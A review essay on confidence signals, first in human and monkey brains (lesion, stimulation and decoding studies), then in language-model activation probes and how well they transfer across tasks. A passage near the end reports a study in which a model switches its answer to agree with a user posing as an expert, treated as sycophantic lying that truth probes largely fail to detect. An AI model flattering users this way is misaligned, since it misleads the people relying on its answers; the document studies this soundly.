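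Specialised neurons can also support a general signal together. If one neuron fires more when a person is confident about a memory and another fires more when the person is confident about what they see, the sum of their firing rates measures confidence in both tasks. But a classifier trained only on memory would give all its weight to the first neuron and fail on perception, even though the sum would work for both.

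Neurons that monitor performance also seem to carry both task-specific and general information. *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* (2022) recorded single neurons while people did two tasks with competing responses. Some neurons signalled errors or conflict in one task and some in both, and the population as a whole carried both kinds of information. Another experiment, described in the review *Cognitive Control*, recorded from inside the skull during three conflict tasks and could decode conflict within each task but not across them. Neither experiment measured confidence, but their disagreement shows how much evidence for a general signal can depend on the tasks and recording method.

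### Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex

Studying people with brain damage can show whether a region is needed for judging one's own answers, which decoding cannot. Four years before the decoding experiment, one of its three researchers, Stephen Fleming, and other colleagues tested seven patients who had lost tissue from the anterior prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right, in surgery for tumours or epilepsy. They compared these patients with 11 who had lost tissue from the temporal lobe and with 19 healthy people. Everyone did 200 trials of each of two tasks, judging which of two circles contained more dots and which of two words came from a list they had studied. They rated their confidence after every answer.

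| Group | M-ratio for perception | M-ratio for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or average confidence on either task. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of the dot task for each person, and the patients with anterior prefrontal damage did not need easier displays to match the others' accuracy. But their confidence on this task was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. The impairment was specific to perception, and the difference between the two tasks was significant when the researchers compared these patients with healthy people (p = .01).

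With only seven patients, the 95 percent interval for the memory M-ratio ran from 0.78 to 1.29. The damage could therefore have caused a modest loss in memory metacognition, but probably not one as large as the loss in perception. The patients also had at least six months to recover from surgery, so other brain regions may have taken over judging memories.

The result shows that perceptual metacognition depends on something that memory metacognition largely does not. The two could still share a signal, since the surgery may have damaged only the route by which information about perception reached it.

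### Magnetic stimulation in monkeys

Cai and colleagues interfered with the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, but only during perception. In the first of the experiment's two parts, four macaques did a perceptual task and a memory task. In the perceptual task, they chose the sharper or the blurrier of two pictures. In the memory task, they watched a four-second film clip and chose which of two frames had appeared earlier. After choosing, a monkey had to keep its hand on the picture for an unpredictable time, about 5 to 11 seconds, to receive water for a right answer. Letting go early ended the trial, so a monkey that was unsure had less reason to wait.

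Each monkey spent 20 days on each task. Daily accuracy correlated at 0.27 between memory and perception, while the M-ratio correlated at 0.11, which was not significant. When Cai and colleagues grouped the daily M-ratios by similarity, different monkeys' scores on the same task resembled each other more than one monkey's scores on the two tasks did (p = .03). They found no such difference for accuracy. They base their claim of domain specificity partly on these comparisons.

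The data don't support so strong a claim. The monkeys did the two tasks in separate periods, so no day had scores for both. A correlation between the daily scores could therefore come only from lasting differences among the four animals or from similar changes over the 20 days. The monkeys' M-ratios also differed between tasks by more than chance would predict, but when the researchers took into account which task had the higher score, the difference held for only two of the four monkeys. Even a reliable difference would show only that one kind of judgment was better than the other, which could happen if both kinds relied on the same signal.

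In the second part, two of the monkeys did the perceptual task while receiving single pulses of transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disturbs neural activity under a coil held against the head. The pulses targeted an area of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. Each pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, while the monkey was deciding, or 100 milliseconds after it had decided, as it began to wait. For comparison, the researchers turned the coil away from the brain, which kept the sound and vibration the same.

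Pulses during the decision lowered the M-ratio in both monkeys (p = .002 and p = .01), while pulses during the wait had no detectable effect. Accuracy, response time and average waiting time did not change in either case. Pulses during the decision therefore weakened the link between how long the monkeys waited and whether they were right, which suggests that the brain begins to work out confidence while it is still making the decision. Consistent with this, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded from monkeys judging moving dots and found that neurons in the parietal cortex carried information about whether a choice was right shortly before the monkey reported it.

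The pulses also changed how the monkeys used response time, a public cue. In the first part of the experiment, slow answers were more often wrong in both tasks, but the monkeys' waiting times were unrelated to their response times. After pulses during the decision, slower answers went with shorter waits (r = −0.20). Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have fallen back on their own speed when a better source of confidence was no longer available. If so, monkeys normally rely on something else even when a useful public cue is available.

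Because Cai and colleagues didn't stimulate this area during the memory task, they can't tell whether it serves one domain or both. They suggest it may serve both, since other experiments have linked it to metacognition about memory in macaques. Their evidence for domain specificity therefore comes from the monkeys' behaviour, not from the stimulation.

### Where the methods agree

Results from different methods indicate that the right anterior prefrontal cortex is involved in confidence about perception. Morales and colleagues could decode perceptual confidence there, and damage centred there impaired perceptual metacognition. The peak that Vaccaro and Fleming found for decisions is only about six millimetres from the centre of the region Morales and colleagues tested.

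The decoding and patient results conflict on the region's role in memory. The classifier decoded confidence about memory from this region at least as well as confidence about perception, but patients with damage there judged their memories about as well as healthy people. The region may receive information about memory confidence and use it for something else, such as choosing between tasks. The surgery may also have spared the part that matters for memory, or the classifier may have detected effort rather than confidence. The decoding result alone would have suggested that the region helps people judge both their memory and their perception.

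Imaging results are more consistent for the medial frontal cortex, where activity tracks confidence in both memory and perception and the patterns transfer between them. But neither the surgery nor the magnetic pulses targeted that region, so these experiments can't show whether people or monkeys need its signal to judge their own answers.

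## Testing language model confidence probes on subjects they were not trained on

Researchers can collect thousands of a language model's answers in each domain, far more than a person could give in a scanner, so they can fit a decoder on one domain and test it on many others. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained some of Anthropic's early models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were satisfactory on familiar tasks but less accurate on new ones. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used a classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The transfer tests below date from 2025 and 2026.

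### From answers to a frozen probe

To run a transfer test, researchers collect a model's answers in one domain, mark them, and record the model's activations. They fit a probe to this data, freeze it, and measure the probe's AUROC in a held-out domain. They usually make the model pick the most probable next word at each step, so that it gives only one answer to each question. Some record the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, and others record them after the answer.

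The simplest probe needs only averages. Let μ₁ be the average of the activations that went with right answers and μ₀ the average for wrong answers. The difference-of-means direction is

w = μ₁ − μ₀

and the score of a new activation h is its distance along this direction from the midpoint m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If right answers average (4, 3) and wrong answers average (1, −1), then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new activation of (3.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (1, 2), so its score is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 2.2. The score is positive, so the activation is on the side of the right answers.

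Changing the midpoint m would add the same amount to every score, which does not affect the AUROC. The midpoint matters only when a researcher needs a cut-off between answers that are probably right and those that are probably wrong.

### A direction learned from trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the end of each question, so the probe had to predict success before the model began its answer.

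The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia. Four of the five held-out sets covered, respectively, which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, which country won a particular Olympic event, and simple sums such as 5 plus 2. The fifth, GSM8K, consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps. In one, a girl sells half as many items in May as in April, and the model has to work out the total from her April sales. All the questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses were rare.

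The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the best layer for each model, usually one between the middle and the end. They then fitted the direction on other trivia questions. Using just 2,560 of these gave the same performance as using the full set.

For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained a text-only classifier to predict each model's success from the question, without using that model's activations. A separate OpenAI model represented the question's meaning as a list of 3,072 numbers, which the classifier took as input. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

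| Test questions | Direction learned from trivia | Text-only classifier trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The direction transferred well to cities and sums, and fairly well to birth years. On medals, it reached 0.77 for the largest model but only 0.59 to 0.68 for the others. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.60, and the text-only classifier did slightly better for four of the six models.

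The trivia direction predicted success on simple sums with an AUROC of at least 0.78 for every model, which makes it unlikely that the boundary lies between facts and arithmetic, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest it may. The number of steps in a problem may matter more. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 13 percent of the GSM8K problems in their experiment. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that an instruction-tuned version of this model solved 85 percent when it wrote out its reasoning and 9 percent when it had to answer at once. The models in the trivia experiment therefore probably wrote little or no working. Activations from before the first calculation may carry little information about which calculation will go wrong.

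They did carry some. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67 percent of answers correctly, compared with 50 percent for the trivia direction. (Both figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight.)

A probe can also rank answers well in a new domain and still classify them badly. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions. But with a cut-off chosen on trivia, it classified only 50 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 77 percent for a probe trained on cities. The scores for city questions had probably all shifted up or down together, which preserves their order but puts nearly every answer on one side of the cut-off. A monkey's decline response could fail on a new task for the same reason.

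Directions learned from the narrower sets transferred less reliably than the one learned from TriviaQA. Each predicted success on its own kind of question, but only some predicted success on other kinds. A probe trained on a narrow set may rely on a cue specific to that set, and few such cues would work across the many topics in TriviaQA.

### "I don't know" answers

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt asked for a specific answer. These questions had very low scores on the trivia direction, generally lower than those of questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction measures confidence.

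The way they fitted the direction weakens this evidence. They marked "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so these replies affected the average for wrong answers. If the activations before such replies were unusual, they would have shifted the direction towards them, and the probe would have learned partly to predict refusals. Refitting the direction without these replies would show whether the link remains.

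Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran a related check on Llama 3.2 3B by removing refusals from the test questions but not the training questions. The probe kept about 83 percent of its advantage over text-only classifiers, so most of what it detected in that model was something other than an upcoming refusal.

### Predicting success from the wording alone

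Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, those with the highest probe scores included Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's. Fame is a public cue, because anyone who knows how famous Darwin is could predict that a language model would probably get his birth year right.

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on more than cues in the question text by comparing it with a classifier trained only on that text. If the classifier predicts the model's success as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it uses information available only inside the model.

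By this standard, the trivia direction gives no evidence of private information on trivia itself. The text-only classifier was more accurate for five of the six models, and a more flexible version was more accurate for all six. The evidence for a private cue comes from transfer to new questions, where the text-only classifier lost much more of its accuracy than the direction did. But the researchers also fitted the two methods differently. The classifier could adjust each of its 3,072 weights to suit the trivia questions, while the direction was simply the difference between two averages. A difference-of-means direction fitted to the same text representations would be a fairer comparison, because it would show how much of the better transfer came from the simpler method.

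In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used simpler text-only classifiers, based on question length or on which words appeared and how rare they were. For a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, the word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 0.85 for the probe. On GSM8K, another set of maths problems, the figures were 0.57 and 0.78. Wording therefore accounts for most of the probe's success on MATH but little of it on GSM8K.

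The researchers also had ratings of how hard about 4,000 competition problems were for people, based on students' results. Probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Much of what a probe can detect is thus how hard a problem is for people. But when the researchers trained probes on the success of GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, those probes predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. The activations therefore contain some information about that model's own abilities.

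How much the activations add also depends on the model. On a set of 784 factual questions, Kazei found that for Qwen3-1.7B they improved predictions of correctness by no more than about 3 percentage points over the best text-only baseline. For Llama 3.2 3B, on questions from TriviaQA and another factual set, PopQA, they added 21 to 25 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B was within 2 points of Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei suggests a possible cause is that Llama 3's developers identified questions the model answered confidently but incorrectly and trained it to refuse them. The published reports on the other models describe no such stage. If this training is the cause, a strong correctness signal may partly result from teaching a model to refuse questions it can't answer correctly.

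Text-only scores also help in comparing datasets. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) treats the best score achievable from simple inputs as a floor and the best score achievable from the full input as a ceiling. Garg tested this on small models that combined the results of simulated studies, where both limits could be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, a probe's score (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still covered about four fifths of the distance between floor and ceiling. A lower score on a new subject may therefore mean only that success there is harder to predict.

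### New topics and datasets within a subject

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in topic, style, difficulty and how its wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate some of these differences. They showed four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters a medical question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Exam authors had written the proposed answers, so the probe learned a truth direction and did not predict whether the models themselves would answer correctly.

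The training facts came from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On new questions of the same kind, the average AUROC was 0.78. Training on seven medical specialties and testing on eight others lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. Rewriting the questions in the style of a patient, a doctor's hurried notes or an internet user lowered it by about 0.10.

The AUROC fell more on new datasets, by 0.12 on MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. On MedMCQA it was between 0.52 and 0.60, close to chance. To test whether the format was responsible, Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA while keeping the answers the same. The AUROC stayed at 0.56. They also estimate that changes in specialty and writing style together could explain a loss of no more than 0.15.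 By elimination, they suspect that the cause is how the exam writers chose the wrong answers.

That explanation may also help account for why the loss between specialties was small. All the specialties came from one exam, so a probe that had partly learned what the exam's wrong answers look like would keep this advantage when the specialty changed. The experiment shows that the probe did not depend on a particular subject, such as kidney disease, but some of what transferred may not have been a signal of truth.

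Lugoloobi and colleagues tested five models on maths, running one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. On GSM8K, probes trained on MATH scored an average of 0.03 lower than probes trained on GSM8K. The loss was 0.15 for probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, probably partly because some of the models made few errors on GSM8K. GPT-OSS-20B solved at least 90 percent of GSM8K, which left few wrong answers to train on, and its probes had the largest losses.

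Probes do not always transfer better from hard questions to easy ones than in the other direction. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation* also reports good transfer from complex programming problems to easier ones, but *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found a slightly larger gap when a probe was trained on olympiad problems and tested on GSM8K than when the two were swapped. That probe still outperformed every baseline in both directions.

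*Shared Doubt* (2026) reports that probes trained in one language also predict correctness in others, though less well as the languages become less similar.

Transfer between factual datasets varies more. Kazei moved probes between three sets of factual questions and measured their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama 3.2 3B, 81 percent of the advantage remained, but for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B it collapsed. The failure was more extreme in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of made-up content, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The TruthfulQA probes tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Training on several datasets together improved transfer to a new one, though much less for the older GPT-2 models.

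### From one kind of task to another

Confidence probes usually transfer less well to a different kind of task than to a new dataset of the same kind. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on other datasets in the same domain, especially in maths, but not consistently in other domains.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tested a two-stage predictor on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first stage is a probe that estimates, from activations after an answer, how likely the answer is to be right. The second stage learns to predict that estimate from activations before the model starts to answer. Kale trained it on factual recall, logic or maths and tested it within and across these domains.

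Kale measured transfer by calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of right answers. With 500 training examples, the error was 0.25 to 0.31 on a new dataset from the same domain. Across domains it was 0.56 to 0.63, and it didn't fall steadily with more training data. Kale concludes that the predictors learn nothing that works across all three domains.

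Calibration error can't support such a general conclusion. Kale chose the questions so that between 35 and 65 percent of the answers were right. A predictor that always predicted 50 percent would therefore have had an error of at most about 0.15, better than every transfer result, even though it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a predictor could rank answers well in a new domain and still have a very large error because all its probabilities were too high, much as Ministral's scores on cities had the right order but the wrong cut-off. The results show that the predicted probabilities are unusable across domains. AUROCs for the same pairs of domains would show whether any sensitivity transferred.

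### Transfer that works in one direction

Google DeepMind researchers studied a more direct form of self-evaluation in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 27B answered a question, saw its answer again, and had to say whether it was correct. The probe used activations at the line break after the answer to predict this verdict, rather than whether the answer was right. The distinction matters because Gemma accepted 68 percent of its wrong answers to trivia questions.

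The second task, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used only pairs for which "neither" was correct, because Gemma seldom revised its answers to the others. A probe trained on these pairs predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.93, close to the 0.99 of a probe trained on trivia. A probe trained on trivia reached only 0.59 on the sentence pairs, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on the pairs themselves.

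Kumaran and colleagues propose that a probe trained on the sentence task learns a general feature that is also present in trivia, while a probe trained on trivia learns something more specific. This could happen if several features distinguished accepted from rejected answers in trivia, but only one of them did in the sentence task. A probe trained on trivia could then do very well on trivia without giving much weight to the shared feature. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one model and one pair of tasks.

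The same study suggests that probes can decode information from activations the model does not use. When the researchers corrupted the answer in the text, Gemma almost completely lost its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break brought back about 74 percent of this ability. Restoring them at some later positions had no effect, even though probes could decode the verdict there.

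### Weak transfer across many tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas made the broadest comparison, with 25 tasks covering arithmetic, logic, time, space, causes and language. They recorded the activations of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, at every step of their written reasoning. They then had each model answer the same question without reasoning, and replaced its last activation before the answer with a recorded one. They labelled the recorded state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it was not.

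The researchers trained a probe on each task to tell recovering states from failed ones, then tested it on the other 24 tasks. In both models, 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks gave an AUROC above 0.5. The average across pairs was 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 within a task. Transfer was slightly better between tasks of the same reasoning type (0.71 and 0.67) than between tasks of different types (0.65 and 0.62). For Llama, transfer was weakest between arithmetic and the other tasks.

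A probe might have succeeded by detecting how early in the reasoning a state occurred, since earlier states recovered the answer more often. Control probes that could use only position had average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.51 on other tasks, so position explains little of the transfer. But the shared information may not be confidence, because a state that produces the right answer when moved into another run may contain that answer or a useful step towards it. The label also differs from the correctness of the model's own answer, since some states recovered the right answer even when the reasoning they came from ended in a wrong one.

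### How distance between tasks affects transfer

The table compares losses in AUROC, measured in three ways. For the medical probes, the loss is the drop from their score on the original exam. For the maths and sentence tasks, it is the gap between the transferred probe and one trained on the test task. For the reasoning tasks, it is the difference between the average within tasks and the average between tasks.

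| Change between training and test | Source | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical specialty, same exam | Mishra and colleagues | 0.03 |
| Writing style, same exam | Mishra and colleagues | 0.10 |
| Different medical exam questions | Mishra and colleagues | 0.12 or 0.21 |
| Competition maths to school maths | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.03 |
| School maths to competition maths | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.15 |
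| Another task, same type of reasoning | Mehrafarin and Konstas | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Another task, different type of reasoning | Mehrafarin and Konstas | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Sentence pairs to trivia | Kumaran and colleagues | 0.05 |
| Trivia to sentence pairs | Kumaran and colleagues | 0.28 |

Probes tend to lose more performance as the test task becomes less like the training task, but subject matter is only part of that difference. Performance can drop more between two medical exams than between two types of reasoning, and a probe trained on trivia works on simple sums but fails on word problems. The number of steps, the way authors write wrong answers and the variety of the training questions may all matter as much as the subject. Transfer from one task to another can also give very different results from transfer in reverse, which no single measure of distance between the tasks can explain.

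All these probe results come from open models older than the current frontier models. Most were small, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. Outside researchers can't run such tests on leading closed models because the companies don't give them access to the activations.

It is hard to say how the results would change with stronger models. In the trivia experiment, probes on the 70-billion-parameter model transferred well across the most dataset pairs, but it was the only model of that size. Longer reasoning may make probes that use only the question less predictive. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B on nearly 3,000 competition problems fell from 0.79 at low reasoning effort to 0.69 at high effort, although on MATH it stayed at about 0.85. A model that reasons at length can make or correct a mistake long after reading the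 question, so probes for such models may also need activations from the reasoning.

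## Whether failed probe transfer rules out a shared signal

A probe may fail on a new task because the model represents correctness differently in each task, so no single probe could work on all of them. Or the model may have a shared signal that the probe didn't learn, because a feature specific to the training task separated right answers from wrong ones more easily than the shared signal did.

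*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) argues that different tasks have separate signals. The researchers had three open models answer questions from seven datasets. NQ and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD supply a passage to read, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain maths problems. A language model marked the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict these marks from activations at the end of the answer, then tested it on the other six. Probes transferred between TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but mostly failed to transfer between these and the biology or maths datasets.

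To find out why, the researchers compared the probes' directions. The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For most pairs of probes it was below 0.5, and the pairs that transferred well had higher values, such as TriviaQA and NQ at above 0.7. The researchers also fitted sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Most pairs of sparse probes had less than 15 percent of their remaining activations in common.

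Performance still fell substantially on every dataset when the probe was trained on the other six. A more elaborate classifier, which chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better, even when the researchers tuned its settings on the test task. They conclude that language models probably have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees rather than 90. Even probes with a cosine of 0.1 or 0.2 may have something in common, since two random directions in the main model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

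### An example with a known shared signal

A shared signal can be nearly useless to a probe. Suppose a model's activations consist of a few independent numbers. One is shared by all tasks, and its average is 1 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on every task. Each task also has its own number, whose average is 3 higher for right answers on that task but doesn't depend on correctness on any other task. All the numbers vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1.

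With the shared number listed first, followed by those specific to tasks A, B and C, the difference-of-means direction is (1, 3, 0, 0) for task A and (1, 0, 3, 0) for task B. A probe's AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is the distance, in standard deviations, between the probe's average scores for right and wrong answers.

The probe trained on task A has D = (1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/√10 = 3.16 on that task, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. On task B, A's own number carries no signal, so D falls to 1/√10 = 0.32 and the AUROC to 0.59. A probe that used only the shared number would score 0.76 on every task. The probe trained on A does worse than that on B because it gives A's own number, which is noise there, three times as much weight as the shared number.

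The cosine between the two probes is 1/10, well within the range that Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. For each task, they also combined the probes from the other six, and the combined probe performed worse than one trained on the task itself. The same would happen in this example, because each probe includes its own task's number as well as the shared one, so no combination of the probes for A and B isolates the shared number. The best combination scores 0.62 on task C.

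Azizian and colleagues also found that adding the separate probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all the datasets. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other, but overlapping directions can also reinforce each other. Adding the probes for A and B gives (2, 3, 3, 0), which keeps the shared signal and points in the same direction as a difference-of-means probe trained on both tasks.

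The sparse probes are also weak evidence, because two probes could use the same signal while having few activations in common. When many activations carry the same information, the sparsity penalty tends to leave only some of them in each probe, and small differences in the training data can determine which ones.

### Faint transfer to the seventh dataset

The probes trained on six datasets did retain some information about the seventh. Azizian and colleagues also set a cut-off and counted how many answers each probe accepted as correct. Averaged over the test datasets, the probes accepted 52 percent of right answers and 34 percent of wrong ones. If we treat these rates as a single point on the curve, as with the bets in the earlier example, the AUROC is (1 + 0.52 − 0.34)/2 = 0.59. When they chose the cut-off by a method designed to limit false acceptances, the rates were 56 and 25 percent,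 which gives about 0.65.

An AUROC estimated from a single point on the ROC curve is usually lower than the full AUROC, so the probes probably ranked answers somewhat better than these figures indicate. Their ranking is still much too weak for practical use, but it is about what one would expect from a weak shared signal mixed with stronger task-specific ones.

Successful transfer to a held-out dataset could also come from its similarity to the training datasets. When the researchers held out NQ, the training data still included TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and when they held out GSM8K, it still included SVAMP. Holding out both maths datasets at once would be a better test of transfer to a new domain.

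### Five types of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that failed transfer shows only that a probe did not find a general direction. They hold that a model has truth directions ranging from very general to very specific, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these. Some human brain recordings show a similar mixture of general and task-specific signals.

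They tested five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical (99 is less than 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical (whether an action was wrong). Unlike Azizian and colleagues, they mainly used statements written in advance, so their probes learned truth directions rather than correctness directions.

In Llama 3.3 70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of statement, and the probes transferred well among all five types. The probe trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. This is much better than the transfer between Azizian and colleagues' datasets. But the same language model wrote the statements for four of the five types, and it made many of the false ones by adding "not" to a true one. A probe that partly detected negation would have an advantage on all four, so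 comparing the probes with a classifier that used only the wording would make the result more convincing.

The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To produce these lies, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a multiple-choice science question, then asked again while posing as a user with a doctorate who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its reply as a lie. For comparison, they used the model's replies to the same question when the user agreed with its original answer.

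The model may not have been lying in every such case. An expert's opinion is evidence, so an unsure model might have changed its estimate of which answer was correct. The model did switch more often when it had been less confident or wrong at first. The researchers got similar results when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, or only those on which it had been fairly confident, but even a correct and confident model can be persuaded. If the model was persuaded, a probe that treated the new answer as true might have been accurately tracking what the model represented as true.

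Post-training also affected transfer. Between four of the truth types and sycophantic lying, AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter base Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the versions trained to act as assistants. Two domains can therefore share more structure at one stage of a model's training than at another.

### A better measure of similarity between probes

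Ying and colleagues also question the use of ordinary cosine similarity. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others. If two probes disagree only along directions where nothing varies, they will still rank answers in almost the same order. The researchers therefore weighted the cosine by how the activations vary in the test domain:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

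where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For example, the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which makes them look opposed. If the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and they vary independently, the weighted cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92.

Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. A low ordinary cosine between probes is therefore poor evidence that a model represents truth separately in each domain.

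The R² of 0.98 is closer to a restatement of whether transfer succeeds or fails than an explanation of why. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained in the test domain and separates true from false there almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely follow it must also do well. The measure also can't predict transfer to a domain that has no labelled examples, because it requires a probe trained on that domain.

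Even the wording of a prompt can make probes look unrelated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained one probe on simple statements about which country a city is in, and another on the same statements preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two probes were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers.

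### Why joint training cannot settle the question

Ying and colleagues' main evidence for a general direction comes from a probe trained on all their domains together, including sycophantic lying. It did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They say this confirms that domain-general directions exist.

A joint probe can score well on two tasks even if they share no signal. In the invented example, a probe trained jointly on tasks A and B has the direction (1, 1.5, 1.5, 0) and an AUROC of 0.95 on both, even though each separate probe scores only 0.59 on the other task. If the shared signal is removed from the model, the joint probe becomes (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0), a combination of two task-specific detectors, and still scores 0.93 on both tasks. The two joint probes perform differently on task C, which neither was trained on.

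| Joint probe trained on A and B | AUROC on A and on B | AUROC on C |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a shared signal | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Model without a shared signal | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Only a test on a held-out domain can separate the two hypotheses. Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on held-out statements, but these came from the domains it was trained on. High scores on them show that one linear probe can work for all those domains, not that the domains share a signal. The researchers acknowledge that their general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones.

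Telling an AUROC of 0.62 from one of 0.50 doesn't take much data. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers from task C, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.04, a third of the difference.

Training on more tasks makes a shared signal easier to detect. In the example, as tasks are added, the weight on the shared number stays the same while the weight on each task-specific number shrinks. A joint probe trained on six tasks would score 0.67 on a seventh, and one trained on 40 would score 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.76 for the shared signal alone. Without a shared signal, the score would stay at 0.50 however many tasks were added. A low score after training on six datasets is therefore weak evidence against a shared signal.

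One result that follows the predicted pattern comes from a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others. According to Ying and colleagues, the study found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on new ones, whereas probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained only on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, also did much worse on new data. Their AUROC was 0.73 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, depending on the model, but averaged only 0.51 to 0.69 across three held-out datasets, SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify). That average excluded HaluEval, where transfer was worst.

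### Finding a signal that an ordinary probe misses

A probe can also transfer better without any new training data. *The Confidence Manifold* compared an ordinary TruthfulQA probe, which used all 3,584 activations of Qwen2-7B, with one limited to five directions chosen by partial least squares, a method that looks for directions that vary together with correctness.

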